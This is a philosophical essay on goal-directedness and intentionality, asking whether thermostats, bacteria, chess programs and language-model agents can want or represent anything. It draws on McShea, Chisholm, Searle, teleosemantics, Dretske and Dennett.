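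McShea later developed the account with Gunnar Babcock, and they argue that mechanisms inside an entity carry out a response but cannot supply the direction. Dung beetles, for example, use the light of the Milky Way to roll their balls away from the dung pile in a straight line, and nothing in a beetle's brain could by itself distinguish a straight line from a slightly curved one. They are right that the beetle needs the sky, but the light doesn't determine that the beetle should go straight, or that it should leave the pile at all. If an engineer reversed the connections to a torpedo's rudder, the same sound would steer it away from the ship. The field supplies information about where things are, and something in the torpedo makes it go towards one of them. The thermostat raises a similar difficulty, since it gets the room's temperature from the air but its target of 20 degrees from the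 dial.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) partly answer this worry by separating goal-directedness from self-directedness. Goal-directedness comes from fields outside the entity. Its degree of agency depends on how many fields it has inside it and how deeply they are nested. A torpedo could then be strongly goal-directed but hardly an agent.

McShea and Babcock accept that a falling rock is goal-directed, since gravity directs it downwards, but only "minimally, negligibly" so. To anyone who finds this outrageous, they reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, with the rock at one end and human purposes at the other. They also count it as an advantage that a theory covering rocks brings the physical and life sciences closer together. *Teleology* similarly suggests that, on Nagel's own principles, the marble could be goal-directed to a lower degree than a missile.

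A term can apply to everything and still be useful if it comes in degrees, as temperature does. Nagel would therefore have been too quick to answer that "goal-directed" is useless if everything is goal-directed. But the proposal needs a way to measure how goal-directed a thing is, and it must explain why the rock gets a low score when the helium atom, which wanders much more, apparently gets none.

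### "Machine wanting"

McShea applied the account to machines in *Machine wanting* (2013), arguing that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. McShea concludes that a machine that runs on pure logic will never want anything, and that nothing will drive its behaviour the way wants drive deliberate human behaviour. Anyone who hopes to build a machine that behaves as people do must first work out the physical structure of goal-directed systems. That structure is an entity inside a field, so human wanting probably involves a behaviour-producing mechanism inside some kind of neural field.

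The middle step of this argument comes from David Hume. McShea gives the example of a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. It can work out that the bear will eat it, but it doesn't run, because no fact about bears entails that the being should care about being eaten. A human runs because human brains produce a desire to survive, and reasoning then helps the human choose between climbing a tree and playing dead.

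The first step is weaker than it looks. A want may well be a physical state, but so may a belief. A proof ends in a proposition, and somebody coming to believe that proposition is a separate event. If logic could not produce wants because they are physical, it could not produce beliefs either, and the being in the woods could not even believe that the bear was coming. Hume's argument doesn't rely on this step. It holds that statements of fact do not entail preferences, which would be just as true if wants were not physical.

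The second step, from logic to machines, has a different problem, which is that a working computer can't rely on logic alone. Infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of premises, most of them pointless, and something else must determine which ones the computer draws first. In a chess program, the rule for scoring positions largely determines this. The program did not deduce from the facts of chess that checkmate is worth having. Its scoring rule came from programmers or training, much as people's fear of bears came from evolution. So McShea may be right that a machine of pure logic would want nothing, but that doesn't show that a chess program wants nothing, because it uses more than logic. A scoring rule may still not be a want, but showing this requires a theory of wanting, which the argument from logic does not supply.

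*Machine wanting* does not rule out computers. McShea allows that the containment can be virtual, so ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants, but he suspects that goal direction works better when the containment is physical and that this may take a new kind of hardware. A language-model agent might be an example of virtual containment. While it repairs a program, the user's instruction stays in the text that the model takes in before each command, even after the agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong file. One could call the instruction a field on these grounds, but one could say much the same of a shopping list in a pocket, and carrying a list probably doesn't explain why someone wants the items on it.

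There is also little evidence that human wants have this structure. McShea and Babcock say that neurology offers little positive support for the idea so far, but that nothing known about the brain contradicts it. In his 2016 talk *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, McShea called his strategy for investigating the neurobiology of wanting "quite vague" and said he had no idea how to implement it.

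### Steering around obstacles

In *The Road to Wanting* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call behaviour "wantlike" when it steers robustly towards a particular outcome. In their view, a rock rolling downhill does little of this. If an object on a mountainside kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines, and so reached the bottom, they would say that it behaved as though it wanted to be lower.

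Thermostats and amoebas have been given as examples of very simple things that behave as if they want something. But a thermostat does not predict what will happen, search through possible actions or learn. If its sensor sticks at a reading below the setting, it will keep the heater on however hot the room gets.

The next example is a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out and takes the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported doing this forty times. In another colony of the same species, however, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows what went on in either wasp's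 brain. They then discuss beavers, which can perhaps treat a leak in a dam as a problem to solve by whatever means work. They explain the whole progression by arguing that more flexible ways of pursuing an outcome succeed against a wider range of obstacles, so natural selection keeps producing them.

The object that avoids ravines suggests a stricter test than returning to one place after a disturbance. A marble resting behind a ridge on the side of the bowl will stay there, because it cannot climb a little in order to descend further. A thermostat also fails this test, because it does not try anything else when its heater breaks. A chess program, however, will give up its queen to force checkmate three moves later, and a language-model agent whose first command produces an error will usually issue a different one. So there are at least two places to draw a boundary, since the lamp test separates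 the thermostat from the marble and the ridge test does not.

Goal-directedness may also depend on how behaviour starts and stops. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require that a system begin an action in relation to a goal and that the action end in a meaningful way, for example when the system registers success or gives up. The marble stops because friction has used up its energy. The agent repairing the program stops when the tests pass, but whether this counts as registering success in their sense depends on what else their theory requires.

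### Having a goal and wanting it

Wherever the boundary between goal-directed systems and other things lies, it helps rebut the claim that a falling rock wants to reach the ground. The rock does almost nothing to get there, and nobody has any other reason to think it wants to. Inferring a lack of desire from a lack of goal-directed behavior is less safe with people, because a person can want tomorrow to be sunny and do nothing about it.

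A system can be directed at a goal without anyone wanting that goal. While Nora sleeps, her kidneys and muscles keep the water in her blood at about 90 per cent. They do this persistently and by more than one route, and it benefits her. But Nora doesn't want her blood to be 90 per cent water, and she may never have heard the figure. When she wakes up thirsty and wants tea, that desire is distinct from the regulation of her blood, even though the tea will help to keep the water level steady.

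The boundary also doesn't determine what a thing's goal is. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. The cat doesn't reach its goal, so its goal can't be whatever it reaches. The cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared, but this doesn't show that a mouse was its goal, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it wasn't waiting for cream. It is natural to say that the cat had a mouse in mind.

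## What intentionality adds to goal-directedness

If the cat at the mousehole has a mouse in mind, then some state of the cat is about mice, even if there are no mice in the house. This property of being about something is called intentionality, and accounts of goal-directedness based on persistence or feedback don't include states that have it. Philosophers usually recognise intentionality by three marks, and a thermostat seems to have some of them.

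### Three marks

An explorer can spend years looking for the fountain of youth even though it doesn't exist, but he can't drink from it. The idea that a mental state can be directed at something that doesn't exist comes from Brentano, who thought that nothing physical had this feature.

People also want things under one description and not under another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, the queen of Thebes. She was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. If wanting to marry someone were an ordinary relation, like standing next to her, it would hold however she was described.

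Finally, an intentional state can be wrong or go unsatisfied. Oedipus mistakenly believed that Polybus of Corinth was his father, and the explorer will never get what he wants. A stone that has rolled into a ditch has no beliefs to be wrong or desires to go unsatisfied.

### Chisholm's tests on sentences

Brentano's thesis was about mental phenomena themselves. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm restated it as a claim about the sentences people use to describe those phenomena.

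One of his tests applies to sentences that contain a name or description. Such a sentence passes if neither it nor its denial implies that the thing named or described exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes because there may or may not have been an honest man, whether or not Diogenes looked for one. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that there is a tub. A parallel test covers "that" clauses. "James believes that there are tigers in India" passes because neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there are tigers there, or that there aren't.

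Nobody can know what is false, so knowledge fails both tests. Chisholm therefore added a test of substitution. In 1944, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower would later succeed Truman, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis is that we never need such sentences to describe what is merely physical, but to describe wanting or believing, we need either such sentences or special terms that have no use in physics. For example, instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, we could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but we don't need that phrase to describe a merely physical object such as a rock.

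The word "need" matters because people do use intentional sentences about machines. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" passes the tests for an intentional sentence. Chisholm did not conclude that cash registers know arithmetic, because we can say instead that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, the register will produce a slip marked 12.

The tests are therefore better at sorting sentences than at sorting the things those sentences describe. They include the cash register and exclude some mental activities. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, noted that sentences with "watch", "look at" and "listen to" pass none of the tests. If Nora is watching the kettle, for example, there must be a kettle, and if the kettle was a wedding present, she is watching a wedding present. Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, separates the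 question of how verbs such as "want" and "believe" correspond to different states from the question of what distinguishes intentional states from all others. A test on verbs could help with the first question without answering the second.

Place also used an observation of Donald Davidson's about animals. In the example, Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man who hasn't heard about Victor's appointment, it doesn't follow that he is pleased that the bishop has returned. If Joe is a dog, it does follow, because "the bishop" is only our way of picking out the person the dog is pleased about. Place suggested that a report of a person's attitude is a kind of quotation, which conveys what the person would say if asked. Changing the words can therefore misquote a person, but not a dog, since a dog wouldn't say anything.

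This is a good reason not to use substitution to test whether something has a mind, since failing the test may show only that the thing can't talk. But quotation doesn't fully explain the case of Oedipus. He left Corinth to avoid marrying the woman he thought was his mother, and he would presumably have left Thebes too if he had known about Jocasta. How he thought of Jocasta affected what he did, not just how others should report it.

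### Applying the marks to a thermostat

A thermostat in a cold room seems to be directed at a warmer room, which does not exist yet and may never exist if the heater is broken. So it appears to have the first mark, and perhaps the third, since it can fail to get what it is directed at.

Chisholm could reply that we can paraphrase the thermostat's "wants" by saying that if the sensor is below 19.5 degrees, the switch closes, and the heater comes on if it works. This doesn't mention any object that might not exist, and it includes everything we need to predict the thermostat. But the complete listing of a chess program is also such a paraphrase, although nobody could use it to predict a game at the board, and a complete description of Nora's brain might be one too. Chisholm argued that attempts to describe people this way had so far failed, but he did not claim to have proved that it is impossible.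 A successful paraphrase shows that we can do without talk of wants, but it doesn't show that there are no wants.

Whether someone wants something can depend on how it is described, and the thermostat does worse at matching this feature of intentionality. If Nora's grandmother always kept her house at 20 degrees, a thermostat that keeps Nora's room at 20 degrees also keeps it at the temperature of her grandmother's house. Nora can want her room at 20 degrees without wanting it at the temperature of her grandmother's house, but nothing in the thermostat corresponds to this difference.

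A language-model agent is more like Oedipus, in that its behaviour depends on how a thing is described as well as on the thing itself. If a user asks it to delete the largest file in a folder, and that file is her thesis, the agent may delete it without comment, although it might have asked her to confirm if she had told it to delete her thesis. This alone doesn't show whether the description means anything to the agent or only to the user who wrote it.

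### The candle and the metal strip

Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when they get warmer, which makes the strip bend. When it bends far enough, it breaks the heater's circuit. *Teleology* describes the function of such a strip as gauging temperature.

Suppose a candle near the thermostat keeps the air around its sensor 7 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, so the thermostat now holds the room at about 13 degrees. Nora comes in shivering and says the candle has fooled the thermostat into thinking the room is warm. Her brother says nothing has fooled it, because it is still responding to the air around its sensor, which is at 20 degrees.

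We could settle this by finding out what the thermostat keeps constant. The candle makes the temperature at the sensor differ from the temperature of the room. To make the strip bend more than the temperature at the sensor would cause, someone can take away the candle and press on the strip with a cold metal rod, adding as much bend as 4 degrees of warming would.

| | Room | Air at the sensor | Bend of the strip |
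|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 20 °C | 20 °C | As normal at 20 °C |
| Candle near the sensor | 13 °C | 20 °C | As normal at 20 °C |
| Rod pressing on the strip | 16 °C | 16 °C | As normal at 20 °C |

Only the bend of the thermostat's strip is the same each time. An observer who opened a window to find out whether the room had a thermostat or a timer was using the same method. Here, this method implies that the thermostat controls the bend of its strip.

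If the thermostat represents the bend in its strip, the candle cannot make it misrepresent anything, because the strip is bent that far. It can still fail, since a broken heater would leave the strip too straight. If the thermostat represents the temperature of the room, it is wrong by 7 degrees. Whether it can misrepresent anything therefore depends on which quantity it represents, which the experiments do not establish. They show what it controls, but something can represent one thing by controlling another, as a driver controls the needle of a speedometer in order to control the speed of the car.

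The thermostat can be wrong about the room only if some standard requires its state to match the room. The owner has such a standard, because she bought the thermostat to heat the room and not to bend a piece of metal. According to Barandiaran and Rama, theories that explain meaning by biological history appeal instead to biological norms, because those norms make error possible. Experiments with candles could not reveal either kind of standard, since two thermostats could behave identically even if people had made them for different purposes.

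The same doubt arises about people. Nora judges whether a room is cold partly by how her skin feels, and with a fever she may feel cold in a warm room. But she can also read a thermometer, and if she concludes from it that she is ill, she may leave the heating alone even though she still feels cold. She may also warm a room for a guest and never sit in it herself. Both are evidence that her beliefs and desires are about the room and not about her skin.

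An engineer could give the thermostat something similar by adding two more sensors elsewhere in the room and having it ignore any reading that disagrees with the other two. It would then keep the room near 20 degrees despite the candle. Somebody with three candles could still mislead it, but it is more natural to call that a mistake, because the thermostat doesn't keep any single sensor's state constant. Nora's brother could reply that it now controls the agreement of two sensors out of three. That description is consistent, but it is becoming strange, and it would be just as strange to say that Nora only ever wants her nerves to be in a certain state.

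### Searching for what is not there

The explorer raises a different problem for feedback accounts. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from its goal at some point. The fountain of youth does not exist, so it cannot send any. Yet the explorer's search is plainly purposeful, so purposeful behaviour does not always need signals from its goal. According to *Teleology*, Taylor identified this problem in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it in 1959 and 1963. The requirement of plasticity faces a similar problem, because there cannot be several routes to a place that does not exist.

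The thermostat is in much the same position as the explorer, because its signals all come from the room as it is, not from the warmer room that is its goal. The idea of signals from the goal fits a torpedo that follows a ship's noise better than it fits a thermostat.

The natural reply is that an inner standard takes the place of the goal. The thermostat compares the state of its strip with its setting, and the explorer compares each spring he finds with his idea of the fountain. Tugby attributes a version of this reply to Adams (1979) and Faber (1986), who explored the view that a goal-directed system always contains a representation of its goal, and that this representation determines what the goal is even if the system never reaches it.

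Machines can also search for missing things. If a user tells a language-model agent to fix a bug that does not exist, the agent may open file after file looking for it, guided by the instruction even though no signal comes from the bug. A chess program also compares positions that will never occur on the board. The argument from missing goals therefore shows that signals from the world are not enough to determine what a system is searching for, but it doesn't show that only minds can search.

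But an inner standard can determine the goal only if it stands for the goal, and standing for something is a form of intentionality. If a repairman refits the thermostat's dial so that it points to 20 when the thermostat keeps the room at 17, it is unclear whether the thermostat has reached a goal of 17 or missed a goal of 20. The position of the switch supports the first answer and the numbers on the dial support the second, but the numbers are there for people to read. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations.

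Anyone who wants to explain aboutness by feedback therefore has to say what makes a standard represent something without relying on aboutness. Chisholm examined several attempts to do this. On one theory, a sign stands for a thing if it affects an animal as the thing itself would. A bell then stands for food because it makes a dog's mouth water. But if one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since they all cause some activity in the nerves. If the sign must have all the effects of the thing, the bell doesn't stand for food, because the dog doesn't eat the bell.

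Chisholm thought that expectation offered a better chance of a purely physical definition. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes, this might mean that he is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if he met her and disrupted if he didn't. Physiologists could perhaps one day describe fulfilment and disruption. But the state wouldn't be fulfilled if Jones met his aunt and took her for somebody else, and it might be fulfilled if he took a stranger for his aunt. To exclude these cases, the definition has to say that he recognises his aunt, and recognising is one of the states it was supposed to help explain. Even this won't be enough if he has mistaken the bus terminal for the railway station.

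The thermostat by the candle resembles Jones greeting the stranger, but we can describe everything that happens in the thermostat without saying that it takes the air near the candle for the air in the room. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectations in infants and animals might also be definable without such words. If so, there may be no sharp line between Jones and a dog waiting for its dinner, or between the dog and the thermostat.

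Another way to deal with missing goals is to say what a system would do if the object of its goal were present. On this proposal, the cat wants a mouse because it would chase one. Tugby imagines an owner who offers the cat some salmon just as a mouse appears. The cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. We could say that the cat would have chased the mouse if nothing had interfered, but unless someone can specify what counts as interference, this would be true whatever the cat did.

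Philosophers have had the same trouble with physical dispositions. C. B. Martin challenged the definition of a live wire as one from which current would flow if something touched it. He described a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so the wire is live until something touches it, yet no current would flow. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may itself be a kind of disposition, or power, and that a power can be directed at a result even if that result never occurs.

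### Is a fragile glass about breaking?

Awkwardly, this suggestion implies that even a pane of glass has Brentano's mark of intentionality, if that mark is directedness at something that may not exist. Fragility is a disposition to break, so the glass's fragility is directed at an event that may never happen.

In 1986, C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued that the usual descriptions of intentionality all fit physical dispositions, and they concluded that philosophers had not yet found what intentionality is. Place (1999), in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, mentions an unpublished paper in which John Burnheim made a similar claim about three marks of intentionality that Anscombe had proposed. One of them is vagueness. A person can intend to put a book on a table without intending to put it on any particular part of the table, or want an apple without wanting one of any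 particular size. Likewise, a fragile pane is not disposed to break into any particular number of pieces.

Place accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion to Martin and Pfeifer's. In his view, the philosophers had described intentionality correctly, but Brentano was wrong to think that only minds have it, because all dispositions do. Tugby counts George Molnar and William Bauer among the others who take physical intentionality seriously and don't treat it as a mere analogy.

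On this view, a rock held above the ground is directed at falling, but it doesn't follow that the rock has even a trace of a mind. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, the view that everything is to some degree mental, and proposes to explain dispositions by their functional roles instead. But panpsychism follows only if everything with intentionality has a mind, and Place gave up that belief.

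One reply is that the glass only seems to have the marks. *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional* (2020) argues that we should understand the marks in terms of thought and how its objects appear to a thinker. A glass does not think about breaking, and breaking does not appear to it, so it lacks the marks. This answers the counterexample, but it means we can't use the marks to find out whether a machine has a mind, since we would first need to know whether anything appears to the machine.

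The better reply is that the glass has too few of the marks. Place himself admitted that he had never managed to construct a sentence about the brittleness of glass that passes the substitution test, as "Joe wants to eat the red apple on the left" does. More importantly, a pane that never breaks has not failed at anything. Likewise, a rock on a ledge would fall if the ledge gave way, but it is not unsuccessful while the ledge holds.

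An agent can also desire the impossible. Thomas Hobbes tried for years to use only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Nobody can do this, so Hobbes had no power to do it, but he certainly wanted to. Tugby concedes that it is unclear whether an account based on powers can deal with impossible goals.

The thermostat can have a goal it cannot reach, although not one that is impossible in the way Hobbes's was. When it is 5 degrees outside the room described earlier, the heater cannot warm the room above 50 degrees, even with the window shut. If the dial goes up to 60 and somebody turns it all the way, the heater will run without stopping and the room will stay 10 degrees short. We can say that it falls short because the thermostat has a setting as well as a disposition to turn on the heater. The glass and the rock have nothing that corresponds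 to the setting. Directedness towards an event that may never happen is therefore too weak to be a mark of mind. The capacity to fall short of something is a better candidate, though the refitted dial shows how hard it can be to say what a thermostat has fallen short of.

Place also distinguished a body's propensity to fall from dispositions controlled by feedback. He counted thermostats among the latter, but thought they differ from animals because a human designer selects their goals, whereas an animal can select the goal of its current behaviour. This is partly right, since Nora can decide to have coffee instead of tea, although she did not decide to be thirsty.

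## Where a machine's aims come from: designers, selection and learning

A thermostat's owner set it to 20 degrees, an engineer designed it to keep a room at the set temperature, and an electrician wired it to the heater. A natural objection is that the goal belongs to these people, and that the thermostat no more has a goal than a hammer does. One could say the same of a chess program, which programmers built to win, and of a language-model agent, which gets its task from a user. If the objection is right, a machine that people make for their own purposes cannot want anything of its own, however it behaves.

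### Thirsty people, thirsty lawns and French sentences

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle compares three remarks. A man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. He also says his lawn is thirsty, because nobody has watered it for a week. Finally, he says the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The man's thirst is about drinking, regardless of how anyone else interprets or uses it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, while other philosophers call it original intentionality. The French sentence is really about thirst too, but its intentionality is derived because its meaning comes from French speakers, who might have used the same sounds to mean something else or nothing. The lawn has no intentionality. We speak as if it were thirsty because it lacks water, as thirsty people do. Searle stresses that this "as-if intentionality" is not a kind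 of intentionality.

Searle treats his own thermostat the same way as the lawn. He will say that it perceives changes in temperature, but he thinks this implies nothing mental. His view goes further than the objection about the owner, which suggests that the thermostat has a borrowed goal. The number on the dial does have a derived meaning, since people use it to stand for a temperature. But an owner's desire for a warm room could give the dial a meaning without giving the thermostat even a borrowed desire, just as a shopping list can record that somebody wants butter without wanting it itself.

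Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must say that everything is mental. Because everything follows laws of nature, everything behaves with some regularity, and so behaves as if it were following a rule or acting on a desire. A dropped stone would be trying to reach the centre of the Earth because it wanted to, and it would be following the rule S = ½gt², which gives the distance S it falls in time t under gravitational acceleration g. He also quotes an article from the journal *Pharmacology* that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" and credits it with making decisions. He asks whether anyone really thinks there is no difference in principle between the "gut brain" and the brain.

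This works against anyone who thinks regular behaviour is enough for having desires. Someone who requires more, such as a setting that can differ from the reading or an ability to try another route when one fails, can exclude the stone without calling anything intrinsic. The gut is a better example because it monitors its contents and adjusts to them. But like Nora's kidneys, it shows only that regulation is not enough for wanting, and leaves open what else is necessary.

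Searle's own answer is consciousness. He holds that we understand an unconscious desire only as one that could become conscious, and that brain processes cause both consciousness and intentionality. He is confident that his computer and fountain pen are unconscious, though he admits he cannot prove it.

### Symbols that mean nothing to the man who copies them

Searle published his best-known argument about machines, the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. The man looks up their shapes, copies out other shapes according to the rules and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program does no more than the man does, so Searle concludes that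 running a program cannot by itself make a computer understand Chinese.

A similar thought experiment applies to wanting. Suppose the slips carry only numbers, and the man spends years doing the sums a chess program would do in one game. He may not know that the sums are part of a game, so doing them can't be enough to make him want to win it.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Others said that a robot with cameras and arms would connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the man could sit inside the robot, where the cameras' signals would reach him as more meaningless shapes.

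This answer assumes that if the symbols meant something to the robot, somebody inside would recognise what they meant. Daniel Dennett has objected to a similar assumption, arguing that something can have a meaning for an animal that is unaware of that meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which gets rid of its rivals for food, but the chick presumably doesn't know it has rivals. Dennett's point doesn't refute Searle's conclusion about programs, because a program is only a set of rules, while the cuckoo also has a nest to act on and a history that explains its behaviour. A thermostat is also more than a set of rules, since its metal strip bends when the room gets warmer. Perhaps a physical connection with the right sort of history could give a state a meaning that no user supplies.

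### From selection to the possibility of error

A physical connection between an inner state and its cause does not by itself explain how the state can be mistaken. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your inner state represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several theories that base a standard of correctness on natural selection. In this approach, called teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what the state, or the systems that produce and use it, were selected to do.

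Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping. Karen Neander defined the proper function of a part of an organism, roughly, as whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that therefore caused selection of the genes responsible. Because function in this sense depends on the past, a part can have a function it is unable to perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is defective because earlier pineal glands were selected for secreting it, and this is true even though no one intended the gland to do so.

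Ruth Millikan applied this to signals by asking who uses them. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so on her account the slap means danger, and a slap prompted by a drifting log is a false alarm. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar analysis of monkeys' calls, in which how other monkeys respond to a call determines what it means.

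David Papineau extended the approach to desires. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that desires of its type were selected for producing. The desire for food, for example, was selected because it led people to eat, which kept them alive. But probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree on a starry night with two carrots for horns, so the first person to want this would have a desire with no history of selection and therefore no content. Papineau can reply that new desires are made up of concepts that got their content from older desires, but then it is hard to see why desires don't get their content from concepts in every case.

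A thermostat also has a function, since people make thermostats because the devices keep rooms warm. But teleosemantics is supposed to explain how wanting arises in a world that starts without any wants, and the thermostat's function cannot help with that because it depends on what people want.

### What a bacterium's magnets represent

Where selection supplies a standard, it may supply more than one. In the Northern Hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so the internal magnets of Dretske's marine bacteria steer them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die. Dretske was looking for a natural case of error, and this seems to be one.

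But if the magnets represent the direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium, they did so correctly throughout, because the bar magnet changed that field. Either the error lay elsewhere or there was none. We can compare the interpretations by considering two more disturbances. Someone could carry the bacteria to the Southern Hemisphere, where the field points north and upwards. Or a magnetic pulse of several hundred gauss can reverse the magnets, so that the bacteria swim towards magnetic south.

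| If the magnets represent the direction of ... | Bar magnet nearby | Carried to the Southern Hemisphere | Magnets reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the surrounding magnetic field | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| the Earth's magnetic north | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| water with less oxygen | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

So error is possible on all three interpretations, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Millikan holds that the magnets represent oxygen, because the mechanisms that use the magnets need them only to point to water with less of it. Neander holds that a sensory system can represent only what it responds to. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and its eyes can't detect whether they are nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured its eyes for detecting nutrition. On her view, a frog that swallows a lead pellet may have seen it correctly. The magnets likewise can't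 represent oxygen, because it has no effect on them.

Dennett and Papineau think that for such simple creatures there may be no fact about which interpretation is right, and that this is not a problem. This seems reasonable, since nothing a bacterium does favours one over another. Biologists might also be wrong about what the magnets are for. Researchers have found bacteria in a Massachusetts pond that swim south when there is plenty of oxygen, which should take them towards more oxygen instead of away from it.

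The choice is harder to dismiss when it concerns wants. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But the kimu would hurry towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf, and some kimu may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence, but it is surely more natural to say that the kimu want to see red, and that this want happened to keep their ancestors alive.

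### Why the strip turns on the heater

Dretske concluded from the bacteria that a creature's state can have content only if the creature can learn. If it could keep learning new ways to detect oxygen-free water, no fixed list of cues, such as magnetic fields or dim light, would cover everything its state responds to, so the water itself would be the best candidate for what the state represents. Barry Loewer replied that every creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is always finite. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for that content to explain the creature's behavior.

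Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, relied on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause is regularly followed by its effect, while a structuring cause is what makes the trigger produce that effect. When a room cools to 19.5 degrees, the cold triggers the heating. The electrician's wiring of the thermostat is a structuring cause, because if she had connected it to the doorbell instead, the same cold would have rung the bell.

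The distinction helps with a puzzle about meaning. A state may have a meaning and cause behaviour without its meaning affecting what it causes. For example, a soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken even if the word she sang had meant nothing. Dretske's solution was to look for meaning among the structuring causes.

One of his examples is a blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. Afterwards, the sight of a monarch makes the jay turn away. Its visual state now has this effect because, in the jay's own past, that state went with a butterfly that made it ill. What the state indicated therefore helps to explain the jay's behavior. The state has also acquired a function, which it can fail to perform, as when the jay mistakenly turns away from a harmless viceroy that looks like a monarch.

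The strip in a wired thermostat also indicates the temperature, and this helps to explain why it controls the heater. But it does so only because the electrician knew the strip was reliable and connected it for that reason. Nothing that happened to the thermostat while it was working gave the strip its role, so on Dretske's account, what the strip's bend means to the thermostat does not explain why it turns on the heating.

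Suppose instead that an engineer gives a controller three sensors, for light, sound and temperature, and sets their connections to the heater at random. Nora presses a button whenever she is comfortable, and each press strengthens the connections the controller has just used. At first the heater comes on when the dog barks. A month later it comes on when the room is cold, although nobody has decided which sensor should control it. The temperature sensor came to control the heater because, in the controller's own past, its readings had tracked how cold the room was, and heating a cold room had led Nora to press the button.

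This controller might pass Dretske's test. He told Dennett in a letter that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment they made it. A chess program that improves by playing against itself might pass for the same reason, whereas one with a scoring rule that programmers wrote by hand would not. The controller could pass even though Nora decides what to reward, just as children's habits are their own even though their parents decide what to praise. Passing would show that the sensor's reading explains the heating by being about the cold. Whether the controller also *wants* anything depends on how reward relates to desire, which theories of desire explain differently.

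Jerry Fodor pointed out that the test needs a line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and he questioned whether anything marks that line. If the jay meets a viceroy on its second day, it is unclear whether it has made a mistake or is still learning what to avoid. Others doubt that meaning is the structuring cause, since a particular bad meal changed the jay, not the general fact that its state indicates monarchs.

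It is also unclear why learning should be able to give states meaning if natural selection can't. One proposed reason is that selection explains why a population has the traits it does, but not why an individual has them. If a choir admits only people who can read music, that explains why all its members can read it, but Nora, who is one of them, can read it because she had lessons. Dennett replied that species also go through trial and error, over many generations, so inborn states should be able to acquire meaning in the same way as learned ones.

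### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett argues that people's aims have the same status as those of machines. He starts with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a certain state, which its owners take to mean that someone has put in a quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into that state, that counts as an error.

The owners then ship the machine to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because the American mint struck them from the same metal stock as quarters. If the local Pepsi-Cola distributor chose the machine because it accepts these coins, its state now means that someone has put in a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, Dennett thinks its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa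 means nothing until somebody finds a use for the machine.

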